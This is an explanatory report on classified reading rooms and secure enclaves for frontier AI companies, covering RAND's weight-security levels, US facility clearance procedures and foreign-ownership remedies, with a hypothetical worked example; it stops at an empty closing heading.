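# Classified reading rooms and classified enclaves for AI companies: what each protects, what it takes, and who pays

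## The two designs and where they came from

Classified reading rooms and classified enclaves are secure facilities for frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable AI models. A reading room brings government secrets into a company so its security staff can learn which foreign states are attacking AI companies and how. An enclave protects the company's own secrets from those states. The proposals come mainly from the United States. The two designs are easy to confuse because both take their physical security, staff vetting and terminology from US intelligence agencies.

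A reading room is a single room in or near the company's offices, open to a few employees whom the government has cleared. The head of security and a couple of colleagues might leave their phones outside, read a report on a hacking campaign against AI companies, and question the official who brought it. They cannot take the report with them or repeat its contents to colleagues who lack clearance. No part of any AI model is kept in the room, so a thief who emptied it would get some US government intelligence but nothing the company had made.

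An enclave is more like a fortified data centre. It has its own guards and staff, and its own network with no internet connection. It holds the chips that train the company's models and the files that make up those models. Anyone who needs the files has to go in through a guarded door, and staff inspect whatever comes out. A burglar who got in could take the company's main product. An enclave may be legally classified, which means the government has formally declared its contents national security secrets, or a company may build it to a comparable standard without that declaration. Some proposals don't specify which kind they mean.

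### What an enclave would guard

A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights, which fill terabytes of storage for a frontier model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* that stealing them gives a thief the result of all the computing power, data and methods that went into training, without having to train the model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the stolen model, the thief needs only hardware and knowledge of its architecture (the structure that exists before training begins), which may be possible to work out from the weights themselves. The developer cannot monitor or restrict the stolen copy.

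Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building and training models, held in code, documents and people's heads. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that these were the more urgent worry because companies were already working out the methods for much more powerful models. He estimated that stealing them would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger, and pointed out that one person could pass many of them to another in a short conversation.

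RAND's researchers instead concentrated on weights, partly because they thought weights were easier to protect. A file of several terabytes is hard to move unnoticed, whereas an architecture is a small piece of information that many engineers need and any of them can memorize and take with them. Aschenbrenner argued that companies could share such information with far fewer people, because probably only dozens at a company need the key details of any one breakthrough.

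The size of an enclave depends on whether it guards only weights or also methods. If it guards only weights, it can be a data centre with a small staff. If it also guards methods, the people who know them have to work inside. Aschenbrenner therefore wanted all research staff to work from a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), the kind of sealed space the US government uses for its most restricted intelligence. Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, rejected that idea in an interview for AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), calling it "very, very far from what's actually being suggested". Nevo said most work at an AI company needs no direct access to the full weights of the frontier model, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. This describes RAND's plan fairly but doesn't answer Aschenbrenner, who was worried largely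 about methods.

### Classification, clearance and accreditation

The US government classifies information by the harm its release could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Some intelligence is also restricted as sensitive compartmented information (SCI) because it could expose a source or a method of collection, such as an agent or a tapped cable. This control is separate from the three levels, so even someone with a Top Secret clearance needs approval for the particular compartment to read it. Security staff write "TS/SCI" for the combination.

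Before an employee of an AI company can read a classified report on company premises, the government has to approve the person, the company and the room. A personnel clearance allows someone access to classified information up to a stated level, though the person also needs a work reason to see a particular document. A facility clearance, despite its name, applies to the company, and means that the business, with its owners and managers, is eligible for access to classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles most facility clearances. The room needs accreditation, which for a SCIF follows an intelligence directive known as ICD 705. An AI company that hires former intelligence officers still can't keep classified information in its offices without a facility clearance and an accredited room.

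Whether a company needs a reading room depends on how the government shares threat intelligence with it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, describes two methods. The government can clear selected employees, or it can write tearlines, versions of a report with the sources and methods removed, which more people may read. Clearing employees allows a fuller exchange, but those employees can tell few of their colleagues what they learn, and they need access to a SCIF. The report notes that Google and some other firms already handle classified data, while newer AI companies may have nowhere to keep it.

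An enclave needs these approvals only if it holds something legally classified. Otherwise, a company may build a private facility with SCIF-style walls, vetted staff and no outside network connection without applying for accreditation.

### RAND's five security levels

Later enclave proposals mostly describe their goal using the SL1 to SL5 scale from the 2024 RAND report, which defines each level by the attackers a system should be able to stop. The report also gives a benchmark for each level, which lists the measures that would probably be the minimum. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

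| Level | What the system should stop | Some of what the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted "spray and pray" attacks | Multifactor login, basic access controls |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying weights hard, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
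| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that for TS/SCI, eight layers |

The top two levels, SL4 and SL5, differ in how much effort the attacker makes. RAND meant SL4 to withstand the sort of operation that a leading state can run more than 100 times a year, and SL5 to withstand the handful that such a state gives its highest priority. RAND also makes a weaker claim about SL5. It says a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that someone could plausibly claim this of a system at SL5.

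That caution reflects disagreement among the 32 experts RAND interviewed from government, the security industry and AI companies. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND presented the benchmarks as a starting point, "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible for anyone. The main obstacle was that companies sell access to their models over the internet, and RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products and normal industry practice could defend a connected system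 against a determined and capable state.

"Equivalent to" in the SL5 row means that RAND asked for protection as strong as the government gives to TS/SCI material, without asking the government to classify the weights. Its SL5 is therefore an enclave of the comparable-standard kind. A reading room has no place on the scale because it holds no weights. A company might aim for SL4 sooner because of briefings, or learn from them which gap to close first, but it would still have to do the work.

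### How the proposals developed

The enclave came first. RAND published an interim report on weight security in 2023 and the full report in 2024. Aschenbrenner recommended the RAND report as the best public guide and turned its technical benchmark into a political demand. *Situational Awareness* called for models to be trained and run in data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like the most secure military bases. Staff would be cleared, and the National Security Agency (NSA) or a similar body would regularly carry out test attacks. Aschenbrenner thought this possible only with government help, citing one unnamed security expert's estimate. The expert thought China could probably steal the weights if that were its top priority, even after a crash programme by the companies alone, and that only something like a government project would reduce the chance of theft to below 10%.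 One person's guess is weak support for a programme of that size, though it fits RAND's view that SL5 would probably need help from the national security community.

Aschenbrenner also answered the objection that so much security would slow American companies down. A company that accepts a 10% slowdown alone may lose to its competitors, but if every company accepts it, the country keeps a lead that grows at 90% of the old speed. Without the security, thieves might take the whole lead. The argument works if theft is otherwise nearly certain and the slowdown is about 10%. Aschenbrenner gave no measurement of either.

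Support for the reading room came from the companies. Early in 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for ideas for a national AI Action Plan. In its reply of 6 March, Anthropic (2025) requested classified and unclassified channels through which AI companies and US intelligence agencies could exchange threat intelligence, and faster security clearances for people in the industry. Anthropic did not ask for a reading room, but people who receive classified reports need a place to read them. The reply also gave some support to the idea of an enclave. Anthropic wanted NIST, the government's standards institute, to write new cyber and physical security standards for the clusters that train and run AI models, arguing that the theft of a single frontier model could undo much of what US export controls on chips had achieved. Such standards fall well short of an enclave,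 however, and Anthropic's security recommendations did not include a government-built data centre for the companies.

OpenAI answered a week later. Lehane (2025), writing as the company's vice president of global affairs, proposed a voluntary partnership in which the government would give AI companies classified threat intelligence, for instance about economic espionage by China. The partnership was part of a larger bargain that would also have freed the companies from state AI laws. Lehane also asked for faster facility clearances, noting that one could take a year or longer, but the purpose was different. OpenAI wanted them for pilot projects with national security agencies and for custom models trained on classified data, which would probably run on the agencies' own premises. Such a project may put a company's weights inside a classified building, but the building is meant to protect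 the government's data and work, and it doesn't make the company's other copies of the weights any safer. A facility clearance obtained for this kind of contract could still help the company open a reading room later.

The government took up parts of both ideas in July 2025. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* has a section on high-security data centres, and GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* quoted its requirement that they resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". This requirement is close to RAND's definition of SL5. But these data centres are for the military and the intelligence agencies, so the plan supports the engineering behind an enclave more than an enclave for a company's own training runs.

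On threat intelligence, the plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which would serve critical infrastructure sectors generally, according to Jones Day's *White House Releases Plan to Build US AI Infrastructure* (2025). Such centers pool warnings among companies, and much of what they circulate is unclassified. The plan also directed several agencies to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, but the bodies named in that passage, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reproduced, were all parts of the government. The plan's commitment to work with the private sector against hackers and insider threats, quoted in Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, was more promising for the companies. A reading room would fit that commitment, but so would many cheaper measures.

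Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, written for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, is the proposal that most clearly backs both designs. Nevo argued that the market would not produce enough security, because a company bears only part of the harm when somebody steals or sabotages its model, and it falls behind if it spends heavily on protection while its rivals don't. The plan includes government-owned data centres built to SL5, which makes it an enclave proposal. Nevo also proposed that the intelligence agencies set up a programme on threats to AI systems, with regular and emergency reports and quicker clearances for key people in industry, so that the agencies can share classified information with them. Nevo wanted to develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them, an approach the essay calls optionality.

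The SL5 Task Force has the same aim but works only on the enclave side. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes it as a project of a US nonprofit with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, data centre operators, chip suppliers and national security officials. They are to produce a draft standard, a roadmap and working prototypes, so that an American AI company could implement SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. That is an ambitious target for a level that RAND called impossible in 2024, and it makes sense only if the slow parts, such as buildings and special hardware, are ready before a company decides.

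### A room for auditors

A third proposal has a confusingly similar name but a different purpose. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish suggested that outside auditors should examine AI models in "secure reading rooms", meaning SCIFs or something very like them. They argued that auditors who can only send a model questions and read its answers do shallow work, and that research into a model's inner workings is almost impossible without access to its weights. But a company that hands over the weights risks a leak. In a guarded room without phones or drives, the auditors could have full access and still find it hard to carry anything away.

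Such a room protects a company's secrets from the people the company invites in. The government need not share any intelligence, and the auditors need no clearance if the weights are not legally classified, so "SCIF" here describes how the room is built more than its legal status. The room isn't an enclave, because the company would keep training and storing its models where it did before.

The case for it rests on two leaks. One of Meta's LLaMA models appeared on a public forum a week after the company announced it, and a model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024, apparently through an employee of a firm that Mistral had shared it with. Volkov and colleagues acknowledged that neither leak came from an audit. They called SCIFs good value for money but left the costs to later work, including the productivity lost by making auditors travel to a locked room. In a footnote,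 they wondered whether this would cut an auditor's productivity by 20%, by half or by a factor of ten. As a milder measure, they suggested allowing research access only from stripped-down laptops that would connect to the company's research system and have no port for copying data.

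## Getting a facility clearance for an AI company

An AI company cannot apply for its own facility clearance and must be sponsored. Under the federal rule on industrial security (eCFR, *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*), the sponsor must be either a government agency that awards contracts or a company that already holds a clearance. The AI company must also need classified information to meet a US or foreign government requirement.

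That condition is harder to meet for a reading room. A company that builds software for a secret defence programme clearly meets it, because the government wants the software. A company that wants to know who is trying to steal its models has a need of its own, which isn't obviously covered by the rule. An agency would have to decide that briefing the company serves the agency's own purposes, and put that in writing. The rule may allow this, since a sponsor can act during the "contracting or agreement life cycle", and a signed agreement to exchange threat intelligence might be enough. But no agency has to read the rule that broadly.

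### Finding a sponsor

Companies with real defence work also have trouble finding a sponsor. MITRE, a US nonprofit, questioned contractors between July and November 2025 for its *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026). Some said that government contracting staff were too busy to sponsor anyone, had never learned how, or preferred to leave it to the big contractors.

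A company usually proves it needs a facility clearance with a form called the DD-254, which sets out what classified information a contractor will have and how it must protect it. Agencies can issue the form while inviting bids, but contractors told MITRE that they rarely do so before awarding the contract. A newcomer therefore usually can't get the clearance it needs to compete for classified work until it has won some.

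MITRE heard from 105 organisations, though it presents its findings as the experience of 6,734 companies. Some of the 105 were consortia and security firms that answered for thousands of members and clients. Only five were nontraditional defence contractors, the group most like an AI developer. The small sample matters less here than it would for a statistic, because the circular requirement the contractors described comes from the rule itself.

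A cleared contractor can sponsor a company faster than an agency can, because it knows the process. Smaller companies told MITRE that they accepted lower margins in return, and that the sponsor could gain access to their proprietary information. A frontier AI company has more bargaining power than a small parts supplier, but it has more to lose, especially if the sponsor is a cloud provider that trains competing models.

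### The application and the people in it

DCSA, the agency that handles most facility clearances, described the stages in a briefing for small businesses (DCSA, 2024). Its staff check that the sponsor has a legitimate need and that the company's package is complete, look for early signs of risk, and start the clearances of key managers. They then analyse the company, negotiate measures to reduce any risks they find, and decide whether to grant the clearance. Jones writes in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, an article on a job board for cleared workers, that the company must submit its forms by day 20. The company must also be organised under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of honest and lawful business. DCSA also examines foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), which can lead to a long, separate negotiation.

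Under eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*, the government has to clear three officials to the same level as the company:

- The senior management official, normally the chief executive, is accountable for the cleared operation and can't pass that accountability to a subordinate.
- The facility security officer directs the protection of classified information.
- The insider threat official runs a programme that gathers and reports signs that an employee may be a danger.

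One employee can fill more than one of these posts. Barring exceptional circumstances, every holder must be a US citizen, so hiring a good security officer doesn't solve the problem of having a foreign chief executive.

The rule also calls for the senior official to base decisions on classified threat reporting, so cleared companies are supposed to get the kind of information that AI companies are asking for. They get it after a sponsor has put them forward for a clearance, usually for some other reason.

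The company lists its majority owners, directors and anyone else with power over its management as key personnel. DCSA either clears them or lets the company exclude them. To exclude someone, the board passes a resolution that the person will not have access to classified information and holds no position from which they could harm the company's classified work. DCSA's *FCL Orientation Handbook* (2021) has templates for excluding directors, officers and parent companies. Exclusion saves a lot of time, but excluded directors cannot see the intelligence behind a security budget request when they vote on it.

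The insider-threat programme could also help protect model weights. RAND's benchmark for SL3 includes such a programme for that purpose, and one team could do both jobs. A company that will process classified information on a computer at its own site must also appoint a cleared manager for that system, though this post isn't needed for a room that holds only paper.

A favourable decision gives the company's cleared staff access to the classified information they need for their work. The company needs separate approval of its safeguards before it can store any. DCSA then reviews the company as often as it thinks necessary, sometimes without notice, and its inspectors may examine any area or container the company controls. An AI company used to keeping outsiders out of its offices may find these inspections harder to accept than the paperwork. The company must also inspect itself at least once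 a year, and the senior official certifies in writing that it has done so.

### How long it takes

DCSA publishes no processing time for facility clearances, and Jones quotes it as being "unable to provide a timeline". ISI's *The Facility Clearance Bottleneck* puts the average at 120 to 180 days or more, but ISI is developing software to help companies apply, so it has a reason to stress delay. One large contractor told MITRE that extending its clearance to another site took a little over seven months on average, with a range of one to 17 months. DCSA already knew that contractor, so OpenAI's complaint in 2025 that a clearance could take a year or longer looks plausible for a newcomer.

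Processing times for personnel clearances are better documented, and they matter because the company's clearance can't become final until its three officials have theirs. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reported 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in the first quarter of the 2026 fiscal year. These figures exclude the slowest 10% of industry cases. An undated ClearanceJobs report gave 243 and 197 days. More than half of that time was spent on adjudication, the decision that follows the background investigation.

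A company whose executives have never held a clearance should therefore allow about eight months for Top Secret, even if everything else goes well. Jones adds that a manager who has been without a clearance for more than 24 months must start again with a new questionnaire. A company can avoid the wait for one post by hiring a security officer who is already cleared, but few companies will choose a chief executive because they have a clearance.

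DCSA has full discretion to grant an interim clearance while it finishes its investigations. Jones writes that in practice it looks for no unresolved foreign ownership, key managers with at least interim clearances, and a completed orientation.

### Clearing a subsidiary instead

An AI company can avoid some of these difficulties by creating a subsidiary for government work and seeking a clearance only for the subsidiary. The government normally expects to find the parent eligible first. But if the subsidiary will do all the classified work, the government may exclude the parent instead, under a companion rule that CustomsMobile reproduces. The subsidiary can then have its own cleared chief executive and board, while the parent's foreign directors and investors remain outside the cleared company.

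This arrangement suits a company that wants to sell models to intelligence agencies, but it works less well for a reading room. The people who guard the weights and source code probably work for the parent, and the company has promised that the parent will receive no classified information. The company could move its head of security and a few analysts into the subsidiary, but they would need an unclassified version of the intelligence before they could tell the parent's engineers what to fix.

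### Routes that avoid a full facility clearance

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has a separate track, which eCFR lists as the classified critical infrastructure protection program. It is closer to what AI companies want, since a company can take part to protect infrastructure rather than to supply the government. An AI company would first have to persuade DHS that it belongs in the program. Approval also gives a company less than a facility clearance does. Under the definition that MITRE quotes from the rule, the two are not equivalent, so other agencies don't have to accept the approval, and it doesn't by itself authorize a company to store classified documents. DHS might brief a few of the company's staff, but the company would need further approvals to keep the classified reports in its own office.

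The Pentagon's Enhanced Security Program lets officials hold classified conversations with experts and senior leaders who have no clearance and whose employers have none either. None of the companies MITRE interviewed had heard of it. When MITRE explained it, they thought it had little practical value because it stops at Secret and most of the work they had in mind was Top Secret. The program also excludes companies that are applying for a facility clearance, so an AI company can't use it during the months it spends waiting for one. MITRE wants the Pentagon to extend the program to Top Secret, but estimates that even an interim clearance at that level would take about 180 days.

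Agencies sometimes prefer a one-time read-in, which is a briefing for a particular person on a single matter. The closest equivalent for a company is a limited determination. An agency can request one for a "single, narrowly defined contract, agreement, or circumstance", in the words of eCFR. A hacking campaign against one AI company might qualify. The determination covers only that agency's information and ends when the need for it ends. The agency has to show a compelling need and formally accept the risk, and the company still has to meet the other conditions, including having cleared officials, so a limited determination narrows the clearance more than it speeds it up.

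Reading classified material at a government site spares a company from building and guarding its own room, but the company generally still needs a clearance. Under the main rule, neither a contractor nor its employees may have access to classified information, even at a government office, until the government has found the company eligible. Defence contractors that have a clearance but no approved storage already travel to what they also call reading rooms, at places such as Fort Meade in Maryland and Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, to see classified invitations to bid. MITRE recommends more of these rooms, with terminals connected to the Secret and Top Secret networks. However, these rooms exist for preparing bids, so a security team that wanted to read about its attackers would need a separate arrangement with the host.

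For an AI company without defence contracts, the most realistic start is probably to get DHS approval for a few people, who would travel to a government office for briefings. They could ask questions there but couldn't return to the documents whenever they liked, which is the main benefit of the company having its own reading room.

### Which AI companies have clearances

Outsiders can't easily tell whether an AI company has a facility clearance. Government agencies keep records of the companies they have cleared, but companies are not allowed to use a facility clearance for advertising or promotion. They are allowed to advertise jobs that require a personnel clearance, so a job advert is sometimes the best clue.

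Mitch and colleagues report that Google and Microsoft already take part in classified intelligence-sharing, which is the clearest evidence of facility clearances among the large developers. It suggests that each corporate group has a clearance somewhere, though it doesn't identify the legal entity that holds it. Both companies sold technology to the government long before they built frontier models, so a younger AI developer can't assume that it will be able to join as easily.

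A model can also reach classified networks without its developer having a clearance. According to *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), Anthropic's Claude was one of the few models approved for the Defense Department's classified networks until early 2026. It was available there through a 2024 deal with Palantir, a data analysis company, and Amazon Web Services, which ran the secure software and cloud services around it. That deal doesn't establish that Anthropic had a facility clearance, and it wouldn't have given Anthropic's security staff any classified material to read. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, is even weaker evidence that the developers whose models it offers have clearances, because the more than one million people who had signed on by April 2026 could use it only for unclassified work.

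### What the Anthropic dispute shows about losing access

Early in 2026 Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to German, the ban covered all federal agencies and contractors. Anthropic sued.

The courts have disagreed. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Anthropic sought a rehearing on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports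 that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The supply-chain designation restricted business with Anthropic, but by itself it would have left any facility clearance at the company, and any personnel clearances among its staff, formally in place. The government ends or suspends a facility clearance through separate actions under the industrial security rule in the eCFR. It can terminate the clearance when a company no longer needs classified information, or revoke it when the company can't or won't protect that information. It can also temporarily invalidate the clearance, which stops the company from winning new classified contracts but lets it continue existing ones if the agency agrees.

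The designation could still have ended the company's access to classified information. If a ban ends the only contract that justified a clearance, the company no longer needs classified information, and the government can terminate the clearance without accusing anyone of mishandling secrets. A cleared company must also pose no unacceptable risk to national security. For defence contractors, that risk is judged by the Defense Department, which also made the designation.

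The appeals court's reasoning gives an AI company some ground to argue that its briefings should continue. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That is a reason for the government not to depend on Claude, but it does not suggest that Anthropic would leak an intelligence report, and a reading room does not supply the government with anything it could depend on. Officials could refuse to buy Claude and still want to prevent China from stealing it, though they might not make time to brief a company that was suing them.

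An AI company can reduce this risk by keeping its threat-sharing agreement separate from its sales, preferably by signing the agreement with a different agency. Then a contract dispute wouldn't automatically remove the reason for the clearance. However, a ban as broad as the one German described could still apply to the second agency.

### Signs that an application is stuck

The earliest warning that a facility clearance is in trouble is a sponsor who supports the idea but can't name the government requirement behind it, or who keeps promising a DD-254 that doesn't arrive. The company then needs a different sponsor, or an agency willing to put the requirement in writing, because more work on its own side won't help.

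A returned package is less alarming, since DCSA sends back 67% of the 1,500 to 1,700 it handles each year as incomplete, according to Jones. ISI blames incomplete foreign ownership disclosures, missing documents for key managers, signatures from the wrong people and inconsistent organisation charts. A new objection after each correction is a worse sign. Contractors told MITRE that DCSA often finds errors a few at a time instead of checking the whole package at the start, so a company in this position should ask for a call with the reviewer before resubmitting.

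If the forms are complete but the process has stalled, the company should check whether a key manager's personnel clearance is still pending or DCSA has unanswered questions about the company's investors. Replacing the chief executive or board members at this stage can add months, because the new people may need their own clearances.

After approval, a company must still report changes in ownership, key managers and sites through DCSA's online system, and it can't file another report until DCSA has processed the last one. Contractors told MITRE that this wait had lasted from a few days to more than a year, and that some of them now hold changes back to report several together. An AI company that raises money every few months would often face this wait. A replacement for the system is due in 2027.

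## Dealing with foreign ownership before a clearance is granted

An AI company with foreign investors can get a facility clearance, but it may first have to limit what those investors can do. DCSA has to decide whether the company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), meaning that a foreign person, business or government has enough power over it to get unauthorized access to classified information or harm its classified work. Under DCSA's *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence*, this power counts "whether or not exercised", so an investor's record of leaving management alone doesn't settle the matter.

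An applicant under FOCI can't receive classified information until it has put protections in place that DCSA accepts. If a company already has a clearance, DCSA can let it keep the clearance while it negotiates in good faith, as long as no classified information seems to be at risk.

These protections are designed for classified information, so they suit a reading room better than an enclave that holds unclassified model weights. DCSA could approve a company's ownership while its foreign investors kept all their influence over the weights.

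### What DCSA considers

DCSA decides whether a company is under FOCI by weighing together the factors listed in eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*; there is no set percentage of foreign ownership that puts a company under it. DCSA looks at the size of a foreign holding and traces it up through the company's parents, so an investor can't avoid review by holding its shares through an American company. Full or partial ownership by a foreign government is a separate factor.

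DCSA also considers whether the investor's country has spied on the US government or US businesses, and what agreements it has with the United States on security and information exchange. An 8% stake held from China is therefore a very different case for DCSA than the same stake held from Canada.

Other factors concern the company itself, such as whether the government has ever penalised it for transferring technology without permission. DCSA also considers how sensitive the information is, so a company that wants Top Secret reports on foreign hackers should expect harder questions than one that needs a few Secret documents.

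Foreigners can also influence a company without owning shares. A loan agreement may let the lender take over operations if the borrower defaults, and a customer who provides much of a company's revenue can threaten to leave. AI developers are unusually vulnerable because they depend heavily on rented computing. A provider that cut off access to its chips could stop a developer from training its models or serving its customers.

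### The disclosure form

A company reports its foreign ties on Standard Form 328, the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025). The government revised the form again in February 2026, according to GSA's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026), but it still has nine questions and the same main thresholds, as Jones, in *FOCI and the SF-328*, reports. The company must answer yes if:

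- a foreign person owns 5% or more of any class of its shares
- the company owns 10% or more of a foreign business
- it earned 5% or more of last year's revenue or net income from one foreign person, or 15% or more from all foreign persons together.

The 15% threshold used to be 30%, according to Mondaq, and a company that sells AI models worldwide could easily exceed it. Most of the other questions have no threshold, so the company must answer yes if it has even one foreign director, one debt to a foreign lender or one contract with a foreign supplier. DCSA looks more closely at a company that answers yes, but the company can still get its clearance.

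The ownership threshold applies to each class of shares, so a company may have to list an investor on the form even if that investor owns a tiny part of the company. Anthropic's Series H funding round raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to an article on Webull. A foreign fund that bought $3.25 billion of those shares would have had 5% of the round but only about a third of 1% of the company. If DCSA treats each round's shares as a separate class, the company would have to report that fund. Holdings from the same country are added together, so the company would also have to report three funds from one country with 2% each.

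Most of the work is preparing the supporting documents. A company must attach its shareholder agreements and a chart of everyone who owns or controls it, and disclose side letters, which are private agreements that give one investor extra rights. For each foreign debt, it must list the collateral and any right to convert the debt into shares. A loan from an American lender counts as foreign if a foreign person controls the lender.

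The company may describe small commercial contracts in general terms, with totals by country, but it must name every foreign supplier whose products it uses in government work. Knowingly giving a false answer on the form is a crime. The government estimates that the form takes 100 minutes on average, which seems far too low for a developer with several rounds of foreign investors and data centres in several countries.

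### The remedies, from lightest to heaviest

When the concern is ownership, DCSA can choose from five standard remedies or combine them. The conditions below come from eCFR.

| Remedy | When it may be enough | Who joins the board | What the foreign owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The investor can't elect a director and has no right to a board seat | Nobody | Access to classified information, and any post with influence over classified work |
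| Security control agreement | The investor doesn't control the company but has a right to board representation | At least one outside director, a US citizen with a clearance | Unauthorized access to classified information; it keeps its representation |
| Special security agreement | The investor effectively owns or controls the company | Outside directors with clearances | Its majority on the board, and unauthorized access to classified information |
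| Proxy agreement | The investor effectively owns or controls the company | Proxy holders, who are US citizens with clearances | Its votes, apart from a say in certain major decisions |
| Voting trust | The investor effectively owns or controls the company | Trustees, who are US citizens with clearances | Its votes, as under a proxy agreement, and legal title to its shares |

A company may get fuller access to secrets by accepting a stricter remedy for its foreign ownership. Under a special security agreement, the foreign owner is still represented on the board, so the government restricts access to "proscribed information", which covers Top Secret material, special access programmes (which have extra restrictions on who may take part), SCI, the codes and equipment that protect government communications, and nuclear weapons data. Before the company can see any of it, DCSA normally has to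 make a national interest determination, a finding that access is consistent with US national security. Proxy agreements and voting trusts carry no such restriction because they remove the owner's representation.

DCSA needs another agency's agreement to make this finding for some categories of information. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has to agree for SCI, the NSA for communications security and the Department of Energy for nuclear data. Each has 30 days to answer but can extend the process by asking for more information. A reading room at a foreign-controlled AI company would probably need ODNI's agreement, since reports on state hackers often depend on protected sources. A company with a board resolution or a security control agreement doesn't need this finding.

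Outside directors, proxy holders and trustees must live in the United States and have no previous connection with the company or the foreign owner. That excludes the former employees and friendly investors whom a start-up might otherwise choose. All the remedies except the board resolution require a permanent board security committee. Its chair must approve the choice of facility security officer, and the committee must report to DCSA every year.

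DCSA may ask for further plans that separate the company's networks and offices from those of its foreign owner, and it won't treat the agreement as final until it approves those plans. According to the eCFR, a cleared company generally can't share an address with a foreign parent or affiliate.

If the concern is a loan, a contract or foreign revenue, changing the board may do little. DCSA can instead ask the company to rewrite or end the agreement, find other customers, or show that it could survive without the foreign money. It can also ask the company to separate the part of the business that does classified work.

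A company that can't or won't accept any of these measures may still get a limited determination, unless a foreign government owns or controls the company and it needs proscribed information. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) programme for critical infrastructure can admit a company under FOCI if the other responsible agencies accept the protections. DHS may then share only information that the government could release to the investor's country. For an AI company under FOCI because of a Gulf state's investment, that condition could exclude much of the intelligence it wanted.

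### A worked example

Suppose an American AI developer called Fernley wants a clearance so its security team can read Top Secret reports. A Gulf state's sovereign wealth fund owns 12% of Fernley's voting shares and has no board seat. A Japanese investor owns 8% and sends a non-voting observer to board meetings. Fernley has signed a ten-year contract to rent computing from a data centre in the same Gulf state. The state owns the data centre's operator, which buys access to Fernley's models and provides 6% of Fernley's revenue.

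Fernley has to report both shareholders because each has more than 5%. It answers yes to the questions about foreign contracts and obligations because of the rental agreement, and yes to the question about revenue because one foreign customer provides more than 5% of it. The observer isn't a director, but Fernley should disclose the agreement that lets the observer attend.

The Gulf fund's shares alone probably require a board resolution. A 12% holder can't normally elect a director if the other shareholders object, though DCSA would need to check the voting rules. Some companies use cumulative voting, which lets shareholders give all their votes to one candidate. If Fernley did so and elected nine directors at once, any holder with more than 10% of the votes could be sure of choosing one. DCSA would also look for vetoes, because a fund that can block the appointment of a new chief executive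 has more power than a 12% stake normally gives.

The Japanese investor's board observer matters more than its 8% stake. A security control agreement is for investors with a right to board representation, and the regulation doesn't specify whether an observer counts as board representation. DCSA might accept a resolution that keeps the observer out of any discussion of classified work, since the stake is small and Japan is a US ally. Fernley could avoid the question by asking the investor to give up the observer in return for regular financial reports.

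The data-centre contract is the hardest part. DCSA considers all the factors together, and the same government is Fernley's largest foreign shareholder, its landlord and an important customer. It could pressure Fernley by threatening to cut off its computing, without relying on its shareholding. Fernley could sign a second supplier and remove any clause that lets the operator cancel at short notice. It could also show that it would remain solvent without the 6% of its revenue that comes from the operator. None of the classified reports would enter the data centre, so keeping the two apart would be easy.

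Fernley would probably need a board resolution naming both investors and changes to its data-centre contract. If DCSA decides the observer counts as board representation, Fernley would also need a security control agreement and at least one outside director with a clearance. Either way, the foreign shareholdings wouldn't bar Fernley's staff from Top Secret material. If the Gulf fund bought 60% of Fernley, the company would need one of the three heavier remedies. If that remedy were a special security agreement, Fernley would normally also need a national interest determination.

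These measures would be enough for a reading room, but they wouldn't remove Fernley's weights from the Gulf data centre. If Fernley wanted an enclave, it would have to deal with that copy first, though DCSA might never ask about it.

### Foreign holdings in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

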